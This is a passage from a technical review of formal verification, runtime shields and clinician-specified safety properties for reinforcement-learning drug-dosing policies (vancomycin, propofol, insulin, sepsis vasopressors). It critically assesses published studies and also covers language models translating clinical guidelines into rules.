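The Rocq theorem applies to any positive values of kₐ, kₑ and V, provided that kₐ and kₑ differ. Marabou, however, needs specific values, so a patient with different constants needs a new check. Daggitt and colleagues publish one set: 4.5 for absorption, 3.5 for elimination, 10 for volume, 30 for the limit and 2 for the dosing interval, all without units. If an interval of 2 means 12 hours, only about 0.4% of a dose would remain in the blood when the next one was due. In practice, the concentration just before a dose (the *trough*)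 is usually 10–20 mg/L, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Guidelines for monitoring vancomycin concentrations in adult patients* (2020). The published constants therefore serve to demonstrate the software rather than to describe vancomycin.

A hospital might be able to use one check for a whole range of patients. The peak per milligram depends only on V and the ratio of kₑ to kₐ, and it is highest when both are smallest. A network that passes with the lowest plausible values of both would also satisfy the condition for everyone else in the range, as long as the dosing interval is long enough for all of them. However, most patients would then get smaller doses than they could safely take.

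### Applying the proof to an RL policy

Many RL policies choose from a short list of doses instead of calculating an exact amount. The condition then gives a cut-off for each dose. With the invented values from above, the cut-offs would be:

| Dose | Highest concentration at which the policy may choose it |
|---|---|
| 250 mg | 16.1 mg/L |
| 500 mg | 12.2 mg/L |
| 750 mg | 8.3 mg/L |
| 1,000 mg | 4.5 mg/L |

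A network verifier could check each row, for example by proving that the policy never selects 1,000 mg when the concentration is above 4.5 mg/L. If the policy picks doses at random, every dose it might pick has to pass the check. The Rocq half would not change.

Sirman and colleagues suggest extending the method to vasopressors. The same kind of equation could be used to limit the amount of drug in the blood, but controlling blood pressure would be much harder because there are no agreed equations for sepsis.

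### Vancomycin goes into a vein

The proof assumes an oral dose, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors infuse it into a vein to treat infections in the blood or organs. According to Potts's summary, *Updated Consensus Guidelines for Vancomycin Monitoring Released*, the 2020 American guideline recommends intermittent infusions of 15 to 20 mg per kilogram every 8 to 12 hours for most adults with normal kidneys.

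This changes the safe dose. If a nurse infused the example's 775 mg over one hour, the concentration would rise from 8 to about 22 mg/L, above the limit of 20. The argument still works, because the concentration peaks when the infusion ends and then falls. With the right formula, the condition would allow a dose of at most about 630 mg.

The single-compartment model can also underestimate the peak concentration, because vancomycin takes time to spread from the blood into other tissues. Sirman and colleagues say they chose it over more accurate models with several compartments to keep the proof manageable. *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring With a Deep Learning–Based Two-Compartment Predictive Model* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses two compartments to predict concentrations.

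The assumption of constant elimination is a bigger problem, because the kidneys clear vancomycin and the drug can damage them. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center lists declining kidney function as a reason to measure concentrations during treatment. But hospitals don't usually measure them before every dose. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *vancomycin dosing guidelines for adults* call for a first trough measurement before the fourth or fifth dose of a regular schedule.

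In the theorem, the controller instead calculates the concentration from earlier doses. Suppose a patient's elimination rate has halved to 0.05 per hour and nobody has noticed. Twelve hours after the 775 mg dose, the controller would calculate 7.6 mg/L when the true concentration was 13.3 mg/L. Its next dose could raise the concentration to about 25 mg/L. A blood test before each dose would greatly reduce this error, as would calculating with the slowest elimination rate the patient could plausibly have.

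For now, the guarantee is that the calculated concentration of an oral drug will not exceed a set limit, provided the drug's absorption and elimination rates are known and constant. This is a useful result for the method, but it does not yet show that the network is safe for patients on vancomycin.

### A ceiling is not the clinical target

Doctors now judge vancomycin mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which adds up the concentration over time, rather than by single concentrations. An average of 20 mg/L over 24 hours gives an AUC of 480 mg·h/L. According to *Executive Summary*, by Rybak, Le and colleagues, the 2020 guideline recommends a ratio of 400 to 600 between the AUC and the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing, which it assumes to be 1 mg/L. *Safe and effective use of vancomycin* (2025), an Australian review, gives the same range for most infections.

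*Is it time to recommend AUC-based vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring only?*, a survey of practice in China, cites evidence that trough measurements have a poor linear relationship with this total and that dosing by troughs may give patients too much of the drug.

A ceiling on concentration still limits overexposure, because a concentration that never exceeds 20 mg/L can't produce a 24-hour AUC above 480. Meng reports that estimates of the threshold for kidney damage converge at around 650, so any ceiling up to 27 mg/L would keep the AUC below that threshold. Proving that a policy stays under such a ceiling is therefore relevant to kidney safety, even though the guideline doesn't set one.

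The difficulty is reaching the bottom of the target range. In the oral example, even if the network gives the largest permitted dose every 12 hours, the doses settle at about 800 mg and the AUC is only about 320, well short of the minimum of 400. The concentration ceiling would have to rise to about 25 mg/L for the policy to reach that minimum.

The condition also doesn't require the network to give a dose close to the largest permitted. A network that always chose a negligible dose would pass every check in the specification but leave the infection untreated. The review *Cutaneous Staphylococcus aureus Infections in Renal Edema Across Kidney Disease* reports that a lower initial AUC ratio independently predicts treatment failure in patients with MRSA in the blood.

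A second condition could set a minimum, such as a trough of at least 10 mg/L when the next dose is due. This condition is also linear in the dose, so Marabou could check it. But a patient who starts at 8 mg/L would need about 1,130 mg to meet it, and the ceiling allows only 775 mg. No network could satisfy both conditions at that interval, so the hospital would have to give smaller doses more often, raise the ceiling or accept a lower trough.

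## Can a runtime guard make an unverified policy safe?

The vancomycin proof applies only to a network that passes its dose check. If a network fails the check, a hospital could still get the same guarantee by adding software that reduces any dose above the safe maximum to that maximum. A shield used this way during treatment is called a *runtime guard*.

A runtime guard can make an unverified policy safe against a particular hazard if it intervenes early enough, has a safe action to fall back on and correctly predicts the patient's response. In simulated patients, a propofol guard kept blood pressure within its limit, but one insulin guard that greatly reduced low blood glucose also caused far more high glucose.

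### Taking over before the point of no return

In a design called Simplex, an advanced controller does the everyday work, a simpler baseline controller takes over in an emergency, and a decision module chooses between them. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need verification. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues used a neural network trained by RL as the advanced controller.

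The decision module relies on a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. Every state in the region is itself safe, and if the baseline controller acts in one of them, the next state is also in the region. At each step:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the network's action goes ahead.
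4. Otherwise, the baseline controller acts instead.

A system that starts in the region can never leave it, because both controllers' permitted actions lead back into it. The region is therefore an invariant, like the concentration limit in the vancomycin proof. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain the network during use without repeating the proof.

Phan and colleagues illustrate the timing with a small rover whose baseline controller brakes. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, and it must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. With 1 cm added for gaps between its sensors, the baseline controller must take over by the time an obstacle is 0.41 m away. In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller then stays in control permanently. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network, but only once every obstacle is at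 least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching.

A guard can also hide a policy's faults during training. On a pendulum-balancing task, the same researchers trained networks behind a guard that replaced every unrecoverable action, so the networks learned only from the replacements. Without the guard, these networks chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such actions during training chose none. A policy trained behind a guard may therefore depend on it, which is a good reason to check the policy without the guard, as Gross did after using a shield to train his sepsis network.

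### Propofol and blood pressure

Propofol makes patients unconscious for surgery, but it also lowers their blood pressure. In closed-loop anaesthesia, software adjusts the infusion according to a monitor that measures how deeply the patient is anaesthetised. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) describes a guard designed to stop this software from lowering blood pressure too far. The software in the paper uses a conventional formula, but the guard would also work with a learned policy, because it uses only the patient's predicted state to decide when to take over.

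The group's earlier verified systems used models of an average patient to limit the predicted concentration of propofol. The 2018 guard accounts for differences between patients by using a set of models that the researchers fitted to data from 10 at-risk patients. For each model, they calculated a *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one infusion plan would respect all the limits over a given period. This is similar to a recoverable region, but it allows any plan, not just one baseline controller's.

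The guard's safe region is the intersection of all the kernels. While the patient is inside it, the ordinary controller sets the infusion rate. At the edge, the guard takes over and chooses the rate that does most to bring the patient back inside.

Yousefi and colleagues state as a general theorem that a single infusion rate will then be safe under every model. That is too general, because safety could require more of a drug under one model and less under another at the same moment. This conflict doesn't arise with propofol here, because all the limits that matter are upper limits on the drug or its effects, and giving less is therefore safer under every model.

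The guard left most patients inadequately anaesthetised, even when it allowed blood pressure to fall by up to 50%. It had to be safe under every patient's model, so the most sensitive patient's model restricted the dose for everyone. The 50% limit is very loose, since it would let a mean pressure of 90 mmHg fall to 45. The researchers had first simulated an ideal guard that knew each patient's own model. With the 50% limit, every simulated patient reached adequate anaesthesia under that guard, but with a limit of 30% or 40%, some did not.

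To reduce this caution, the guard can rule out models during the operation. It compares the measured blood pressure with each model's prediction and discards any model that is wrong by more than 17 percentage points, the largest error the researchers found when fitting the models. It then recalculates the safe region from the remaining models. With this addition, all the simulated patients reached adequate anaesthesia and stayed within the 50% limit. If the blood-pressure sensor fails, the guard discards no models and stays cautious.

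No patient in the study received propofol under this guard. The recorded data showed that a few minutes of blood-pressure readings can rule out some models. However, the simulated patients came from the same models that the guard used, so the correct model was always in its set. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Their simulations used nine models, and a new patient from the same population would have about a one in 10 chance of being more sensitive to propofol than all nine.

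### Why an insulin pump can only stop

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor with a pump that doses insulin automatically. Nobody can remove insulin once it is under the skin, and it keeps lowering glucose for hours. The pump cannot raise glucose directly, so after an excessive dose it can only stop delivering insulin.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L, the lower safety limit is 4, and the insulin already given will lower glucose by 3. If the pump stops now, glucose will settle at 5. If the policy first gives a dose that lowers glucose by another 2, glucose will fall to 3 even if the pump stops immediately afterwards. That dose is unrecoverable even though the current reading is above the limit, so a guard that waited for glucose to reach 4 would act too late.

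Phan and colleagues tested their guard on this problem in 2019. It allowed a dose only if stopping the pump afterwards would keep glucose at or above 4 mmol/L. They deliberately under-trained the network so that the guard would have mistakes to catch. The guard took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs, and the network learned from its rejected doses. The guard never took over in the remaining 9,600 runs. When tested from the same 1,000 starting points, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained network never did. The researchers also report that the network needed only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining.

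The researchers tested the design on an easy patient, a linear model with known parameters, and the guard simulated that same model to check whether a state was recoverable. They also assumed that the guard could observe the patient's full state, including insulin that had not yet acted.

Real sensors give only a delayed and noisy estimate of blood glucose. To handle this, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, trained a network to imitate a model-based controller. The controller had access to the simulated patient's true state, while the network received only sensor readings, meals and past doses. In simulation, the network kept glucose in the safe range about 8–12% longer than the conventional method, which first estimates the patient's state. A guard of Phan's type still needs that estimate, because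 it has to predict the effect of insulin already in the body.

Stopping the pump protects the patient from low glucose but not from high glucose. Phan and colleagues left high glucose out of their definition of an unrecoverable state, so their guard could keep the pump off while glucose climbed.

### Less low glucose, more high glucose

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured both hazards in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested whether policies that stay within safety limits in training still do so with new patients. The change of patients is a *distribution shift*, meaning that conditions during use differ from those in training.

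Their simulator models 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults, each of whom can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. The researchers tested eight RL algorithms designed to stay within safety limits. They trained each policy on one virtual patient in day-long simulations, then tested it for seven days on the nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

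Seven of the algorithms kept the training patient's glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L) 83–89% of the time. On new patients, that share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in that range only 37% of the time, even on its training patient. Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient to reflect how scarce individual data can be, but training on several might have reduced the drop.

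They then added two guards, without retraining the policies. The rule-based shield uses current readings:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it gives carbohydrate and blocks insulin.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks insulin doses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a dose of insulin unless a lot is still active.

The predictive shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead for the doses the policy favours. It then makes the policy less likely to choose any dose whose forecast glucose is too low or too high.

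The table gives the type 1 results for two of the algorithms, CPO (constrained policy optimization) and PPO-Lag (a version of PPO that penalises unsafe outcomes).

| Policy and guard | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no added guard | 12.43% | 0.34% | 81.7% |
| CPO, rule-based shield | 1.83% | 7.11% | 82.7% |
| CPO, predictive shield | 5.52% | 0.17% | 86.9% |
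| PPO-Lag, no added guard | 13.33% | 1.99% | 78.7% |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based shield | 3.47% | 14.17% | 73.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive shield | 4.04% | 2.39% | 85.8% |

(Kwon and colleagues do not define what the event percentages are a share of. They can't be shares of time, because the rows don't add up to 100%.)

The rule-based shield made low glucose less common and high glucose more common for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. An overall risk score, which counts low glucose more heavily, also got worse for all eight. Kwon and colleagues attribute these results to a cycle in which the shield forces a large insulin dose when glucose is high, glucose falls too low, and the shield then gives carbohydrate, which raises glucose again. The shield's rule for falling glucose can make this worse by blocking a dose just before a meal, when the patient needs it.

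The simulator rejects insulin doses when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, so even the policies with no added guard ran behind some simple rules. CPO and PPO-Lag still had low-glucose event rates above 12%, because the insulin that lowers glucose to that level is already in the body when the simulator starts rejecting doses.

A similar problem arose with propofol, where the guard that protected every patient's blood pressure left most of them too lightly anaesthetised. A guard's safe region needs to account for every serious hazard, not only the one that prompted its design. Sometimes this will leave no safe region. No guard can then enforce all the limits, and clinicians have to relax one or add another treatment.

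The predictive shield clearly strikes a better balance between preventing low and high glucose. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised time in range by more than 13 percentage points for both CPO and PPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues write that in type 1 it reduced both hazards for every algorithm, but their results show small increases in high glucose for four of the eight. The rule-based shield prevented more low-glucose events than the predictive shield for every algorithm in type 1, so a doctor whose patient is prone to dangerous lows might prefer it.

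The predictive shield also intervened in 17–34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm. At that rate, it is more like a second controller than an occasional safeguard, so it needs as much scrutiny as the policy.

### Does the predictive shield come with a proof?

The predictive shield has a safety proof that depends on how accurate the forecasts are. The shield treats a dose as unsafe if forecast glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast is never more than 10 too high, a forecast of at least 80 means that true glucose stays at or above 70. The theorem shows that if forecasts are this accurate at least 95% of the time, for example, a permitted dose is safe for the forecast period with at least 95% probability.

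The reasoning is sound, but Kwon and colleagues don't report how often their forecasts meet this standard. The average error was only 2.8 mg/dL in their main test, but ranged from about 8 to 30 in a second test that grouped results by age and diabetes type. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeded the margin of 10 mg/dL. Children with type 1 diabetes had the largest average error, at 30. A margin of 30 at both ends would narrow the permitted range to 100 to 150 mg/dL and still wouldn't cover above-average errors in that group.

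High accuracy for each forecast would not be enough for long-term use. A week contains 84 two-hour periods. If each had an independent 1% chance of a dangerous forecast error, the chance of at least one error in the week would be 57%.

The shield in the experiments was also weaker than the theorem assumes, because it lowered the probability of an unsafe dose instead of blocking the dose. At the weakest setting, it divided the odds by about 150, so a policy that preferred an unsafe dose to a safe one by 1,000 to 1 would still choose the unsafe dose 87% of the time. The researchers also switched off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that overlaps the first stage of low glucose, because small errors there made the shield overreact.

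Finally, a forecast that stays safe for two hours doesn't guarantee that the patient is in a recoverable region. A dose could pass the check even if it would push glucose below 70 ten minutes after the forecast ends. The patient could still eat something, but a pump can't make that happen on its own, and it may not help someone who is asleep. The case for the predictive shield therefore rests on its good simulation results, not on the theorem.

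### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for a policy's failures before anyone uses it. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines model checking with a search for counterexamples. One of its three test problems was an insulin policy that chose a dose for a simulated patient every 10 minutes for a day, aiming to keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL.

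The method groups recorded states into clusters, builds a small graph of how the policy moves between them, and checks the graph with Storm. It then starts simulated runs from the states that look riskiest and alters the patient's state during these runs to create situations that are rare in the records.

Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each test problem. Le and colleagues' guided search found many more in the two navigation problems, where it also beat two rival search methods. On the insulin problem, a rival called DRLFuzz found the most, with 100. But the failures the guided search found were more varied and less like the recorded data, so they may be more useful to a developer than a hundred similar ones.

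These counts may not match how often glucose actually leaves the safe range, because the algorithm, as the researchers describe it, records a violation when a learned estimate of risk crosses a threshold. Altering the state could also produce a combination of readings that no real patient would have. Storm's violations may also be false alarms, because the graph's action matched the policy's in only 37% of the insulin clusters. A developer should therefore replay each one in the full simulator, starting from a realistic patient, before treating it as proof that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues write that any violation Storm finds shows this with certainty.

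One confirmed counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe in the model, but finding none doesn't show that it is safe. For example, after Le and colleagues added a shield, Storm found no violations in either navigation problem, but the guided search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other. A targeted search also doesn't measure how often a policy fails, because it starts from unusual and risky states.

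Le and colleagues offer a guarantee that their method will probably find a violation if one exists. The guarantee assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts from a state marked as high-risk, that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere, and that the method can recognise unfamiliar situations. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the 37% match gives little reason to accept the first assumption for insulin. A proof that no failure exists would have to cover the whole model rather than a rough graph of it.

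The researchers did not test their shield on the insulin policy because they thought the long delay between a dose and its harm would make an effective shield difficult to train. Their search could still help test guards built by others. Good starting points for testing Kwon and colleagues' predictive shield would be glucose readings between 60 and 80 mg/dL and doses whose effect peaks more than two hours later.

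## What do clinicians contribute to the safety properties?

Clinicians have to judge whether a property describes real harm, because a model checker or guard can only enforce it. The vancomycin proof, for example, is about an oral dose of a drug that doctors normally infuse. Clinicians also have to name the hazards, set thresholds and durations, and decide which exceptions are legitimate. When the software finds a failure, they judge whether it matters, and when two aims conflict, they decide which comes first.

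Gross says medical interpretation is outside his expertise and leaves involving clinicians in writing the properties to future work. The AI Clinician shows more clearly what that involvement looks like.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Some of the AI Clinician's creators later worked with safety engineers at the University of York. One engineer, Yan Jia, noticed that the system had no fixed rules to stop it making obviously dangerous decisions, according to *Rewards and reprimands*, the university's blog post about the project. Festor and colleagues then used the literature and expert opinion to define four such decisions, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. Clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds.

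| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Mean pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 L of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

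(Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.)

Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which is surprising because this decision was chosen for being obviously dangerous. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have milder organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. Others were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients. Abnormally high pressure can also be appropriate, since some patients with bleeding around the brain need it.

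The 54% therefore includes both mistakes and sensible decisions, and the records don't show which are which. A property that copied the first row of the table exactly would count both as failures.

The definitions also depended on the available data. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for a patient's fluid volume, but they had no better measure. They left out other hazards that clinicians would recognise, such as giving a large amount of fluid quickly to someone with heart failure.

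### What changed after retraining

The dataset contains 984,269 decision points. Doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of them, and the original AI policy would have done so at 20,079. The policy did better than doctors on three hazards, with no clear difference on withholding fluid. The doctors' counts for the four hazards add up to exactly 1,000 more than their reported total. Some decisions may count under two hazards, but such a round difference looks like an error.

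Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original policy.

They chose the figure of 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy, but it also implies a clinical judgement. If the study kept the AI Clinician's original rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy would gain by making a hazardous decision whenever that raised the estimated chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Clinicians might accept that trade-off, but they should be consulted about it.

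A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it, so the retrained policy still lacks the fixed rules that Jia had noticed were missing. Coarse states may also help explain why so many hazardous decisions remain. If the new version kept the original's 750 states, a state with an acceptable average pressure could still include patients whose pressure was below 55, and the policy could not treat them differently from the others in that state. A shield could distinguish these patients if it used each patient's actual pressure.

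Festor and colleagues report that making the policy safer reduced its estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90. These estimates are hard to believe because, with the original rewards, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

### A limit on sudden dose changes

None of the four hazards involves time, but some treatments are dangerous only because of what came before. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) examined abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, a danger that Choudhary and colleagues also raise about ICU-Sepsis. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of minutes at most, so a sudden drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse.

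The researchers trained a network on records from the same database, with five dose levels. They then counted how many of 2,160 test patients would go from no vasopressor to the top level, or back, in one step. Doctors had done this to 2.6% of patients, while the learned policy would have done it to 35%.

To reduce large dose changes, Jia and colleagues gave the network the latest change in dose as an extra input and added a training penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The share of large changes fell to 7.9%, still three times the doctors' rate. The policy's estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage. Much of that advantage may have depended on doses that no clinician would give.

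The cut-off allows a dose change that is hardly any safer than one it penalizes. The researchers used the middle of each dose range to calculate changes. Going from no dose to the top level is a change of 0.786, which is penalized, while going from the lowest non-zero level to the top is a change of 0.746, which is not. A clinician reviewing the rule would probably have asked for a lower cut-off.

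The 35% may also differ from what would happen in practice. The policy never treated these patients, so it made each recommendation for a condition that the doctors' doses had produced. Model checking avoids this particular problem because each state in the induced Markov chain follows from the policy's own choices.

### One rule, two formulas

Suppose a clinician asks for the rule "do not withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure". The label `low_bp` can mark states with low pressure, and `vp0` those in which the policy gives no vasopressor. For a single step, the rule becomes

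`P<=0.01 [ F (low_bp & vp0) ]`

At most 1% of patients may then ever go untreated in this way. This requirement can be written in ordinary PCTL, and checking it would answer the question Gross raises but leaves open.

The clinician may object that one low reading is not enough and that the rule should apply only when this happens at two steps in a row. If `untreated` stands for `low_bp & vp0`, the natural formula is

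`P<=0.01 [ F (untreated & X untreated) ]`

where X means "at the next step". This is not a PCTL formula. In PCTL, every F, U or X must have its own P directly in front of it, and this X has none.

Adding a P changes the question. The formula

`P=? [ F (untreated & P>=0.2 [ X untreated ]) ]`

gives the probability of reaching an untreated state from which the chance of staying untreated is at least 20%. Suppose half of all patients go untreated at one step, 30% of those go untreated at the next step too, and nobody does after that. The clinician wants to know about the 15% of patients who go untreated twice in a row. The PCTL formula gives 50%. If the inner limit is above 30%, it gives 0. No choice of limit produces 15%.

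A complete ban, where the acceptable probability is zero, is easier to express in PCTL. The rule forbids any reachable untreated state that has some chance of leading to another untreated state. But clinicians will rarely want a complete ban on something that has legitimate exceptions.

One of the two ways to write the version with a number is in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes a single course of events and lets operators such as F and X combine freely. PRISM accepts LTL formulas inside its P operator, so it can check the two-step formula as written.

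The other way is to add a memory variable to the model. Let `n` count consecutive untreated steps. It goes up by one, to a maximum of two, whenever the new state is untreated, and returns to zero otherwise. The rule is then plain PCTL again:

`P<=0.01 [ F n=2 ]`

The model grows slightly here, because only untreated states need two copies, one for `n=1` and one for `n=2`. About a quarter of Gross's 717 states have low pressure, so the larger model would have at most about 900 states. A rule covering 12 steps would need up to 12 copies of each untreated state.

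The check works even if the policy never receives `n` as an input. Giving the policy that input, as Jia and colleagues did with the change in dose, should make the rule easier to learn.

### Which pressure, for how long, after how much fluid?

In both formulas, the hard clinical questions are about how to define the label. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg in septic shock and accepts readings within about 5 mmHg of it. For patients aged 65 or over, it suggests a range of 60 to 65 mmHg. The lower end is therefore 60 mmHg for everyone, which would be a reasonable cut-off. Festor and colleagues used 55 mmHg. A target and a safety limit serve different purposes, so a team shouldn't simply copy 65 into the property.

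The panel also suggests giving fluid first, at least 30 mL per kilogram within three hours, and adding a vasopressor if low pressure persists. A policy that gave only fluid to a patient whose pressure had just fallen would be following this advice, but it would break the one-step formula. A better definition of `untreated` is

`map<60 & fluid>=30 & vp0`

where `map` is mean pressure and `fluid` is the total given so far in mL per kilogram.

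This creates a new loophole, because a policy that never gives 30 mL per kilogram cannot break the rule. The team would need another property to cover patients who receive neither treatment, the hazard in the first row of Festor and colleagues' table.

Duration is harder to specify because the panel says "persists" without giving a number of minutes, and the sepsis model moves in four-hour steps. Two untreated steps could mean eight hours of low pressure, which is far too long for a condition that the panel calls an emergency. Expressing a limit of, say, 30 minutes would require a model with shorter steps.

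The panel also makes an exception for unstable shock, when a patient may need both treatments at once. Doctors recognise it partly from mottled or ashen skin. Gross lists no group of features that covers skin, so no label in his model can represent that sign.

Gross labels the lowest quarter of states as "low" blood pressure instead of setting a clinical threshold, so a quarter of states would get this label even in a model built from healthy people. In Festor and colleagues' data, pressure was below 55 only 3% of the time, so Gross's label almost certainly includes many patients whose pressure would not worry a doctor.

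Replacing it with a cut-off in mmHg could cause the opposite problem. Each state holds the average readings of a group, and very few groups may average below 55 even if some contain patients at 45. A property can pass only because no state has the label. Before trusting a result, the team should count the labelled states and check how much patients vary within each.

Safety properties are easier to specify for insulin policies, because diabetes specialists have agreed on both glucose levels and durations. A 2019 international consensus advises most adults with diabetes to spend more than 70% of the time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, less than 4% below that range and less than 1% below 3.0. With a reading every five minutes, 4% is about 11 readings a day, and a model checker can calculate the expected number of low readings under a policy. The exceptions in the consensus include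 a stricter limit on low glucose for older people and others at high risk.

Researchers don't always use the agreed blood glucose range. Le and colleagues' insulin test used a range of only about 3.6 to 5.8 mmol/L, which would count many acceptable readings as violations.

### When experts disagree

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 15,653 intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure for groups of similar patients whose doctors had chosen different treatments. They found 19 such groups. Their policies choose a treatment only in those groups and follow usual practice elsewhere, so clinicians have a short list of groups to inspect.

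Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies to raise blood pressure, to lower the predicted risk of death and to improve final survival. In one group, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements looked reassuring. Doctors and the policy trained to raise pressure tended to give a vasopressor. The other two policies gave nothing, which the researchers consider reasonable.

Doctors were divided on the two groups with the lowest blood pressure. The policy trained on blood pressure and the one trained on risk of death both recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had learned that treatment brings little benefit in such severe cases.

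Checking the policy against a rule that forbids withholding vasopressors would turn up the same violation in all three groups. A clinician might dismiss the violation in the mild group as harmless. In the other two, the policy may have learned to withhold vasopressors from the sickest patients because many such patients in the records died regardless of treatment. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to read the counterexamples as well as write the rule.

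When clinicians disagree about treatment, a safety property shouldn't forbid any option that experts accept. After the first 30 mL per kilogram of fluid, for example, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests either a generous or a restrictive approach. If they disagree only about a number in the property, a team can check several values. Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, and the policy's advantage on three of the hazards didn't depend on the threshold.

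Conflicts between aims are the most difficult because more calculation won't resolve them. For instance, the hospital has to decide how much additional low glucose it would accept to prevent high glucose, and record who made that decision.

The strength of the evidence should also affect how strictly a property is applied. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for giving fluid before vasopressors as very low, so it makes more sense to report how often a policy departs from that sequence than to reject the policy for doing so.

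### Learning properties from records

Software can also suggest properties from past cases, which is called *specification mining*. A person supplies a template, such as "if pressure stays below *a* for *b* hours, give a vasopressor", and the software looks for values of *a* and *b* that fit most of those cases.

Mining rules from recorded behaviour works well when that behaviour is nearly always right. In sepsis it often isn't, or at least nobody can tell from the data. Doctors withheld treatment in 54% of the cases that Festor and colleagues labelled hazardous, so a mining program would either find no rule against withholding treatment or lower its threshold until one appeared. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark's rule for admissible actions has a similar weakness.

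Mining records is more useful for finding exceptions. Festor and colleagues' analysis linked untreated low blood pressure with low lactate and mild organ failure. That suggests a draft exception, "unless lactate is normal and organ failure is mild", which clinicians could accept, change or reject. Records can also show what limits are achievable. Doctors made extreme dose jumps at a rate of 2.6%, so a policy could be held to that limit, although some of the doctors' jumps may have been mistakes.

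### Can language models write the properties?

Guidelines already contain hundreds of rules, but converting them by hand is slow. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) notes that *Arden Syntax* and *PROforma*, two early languages for encoding guidelines, needed structured data. Several recent projects use a language model to convert the rules.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British cancer guidelines into logical rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and judged about 55% of the lung cancer translations fully correct. Results were better for the pancreatic cancer guideline, but the examples in the prompt came from it, so lung cancer is the fairer test.

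Most errors were omissions, such as a missing "urgent", and the model rarely invented content. It had particular trouble with the order of steps. When a recommendation said to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions. About 89% of the resulting recommendations were correct, but 23% of the recommendations that should have appeared were missing. The researchers attribute most of these errors to the step that extracts facts about the patient, not to the rules.

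Xie and Du (2026) report a higher figure in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to translate 12 Chinese guidelines on a class of drugs for diabetes, heart and kidney disease into rules. One of the authors checked 565 rules and found 80.1% exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could become a rule that also applied to people without type 2 diabetes.

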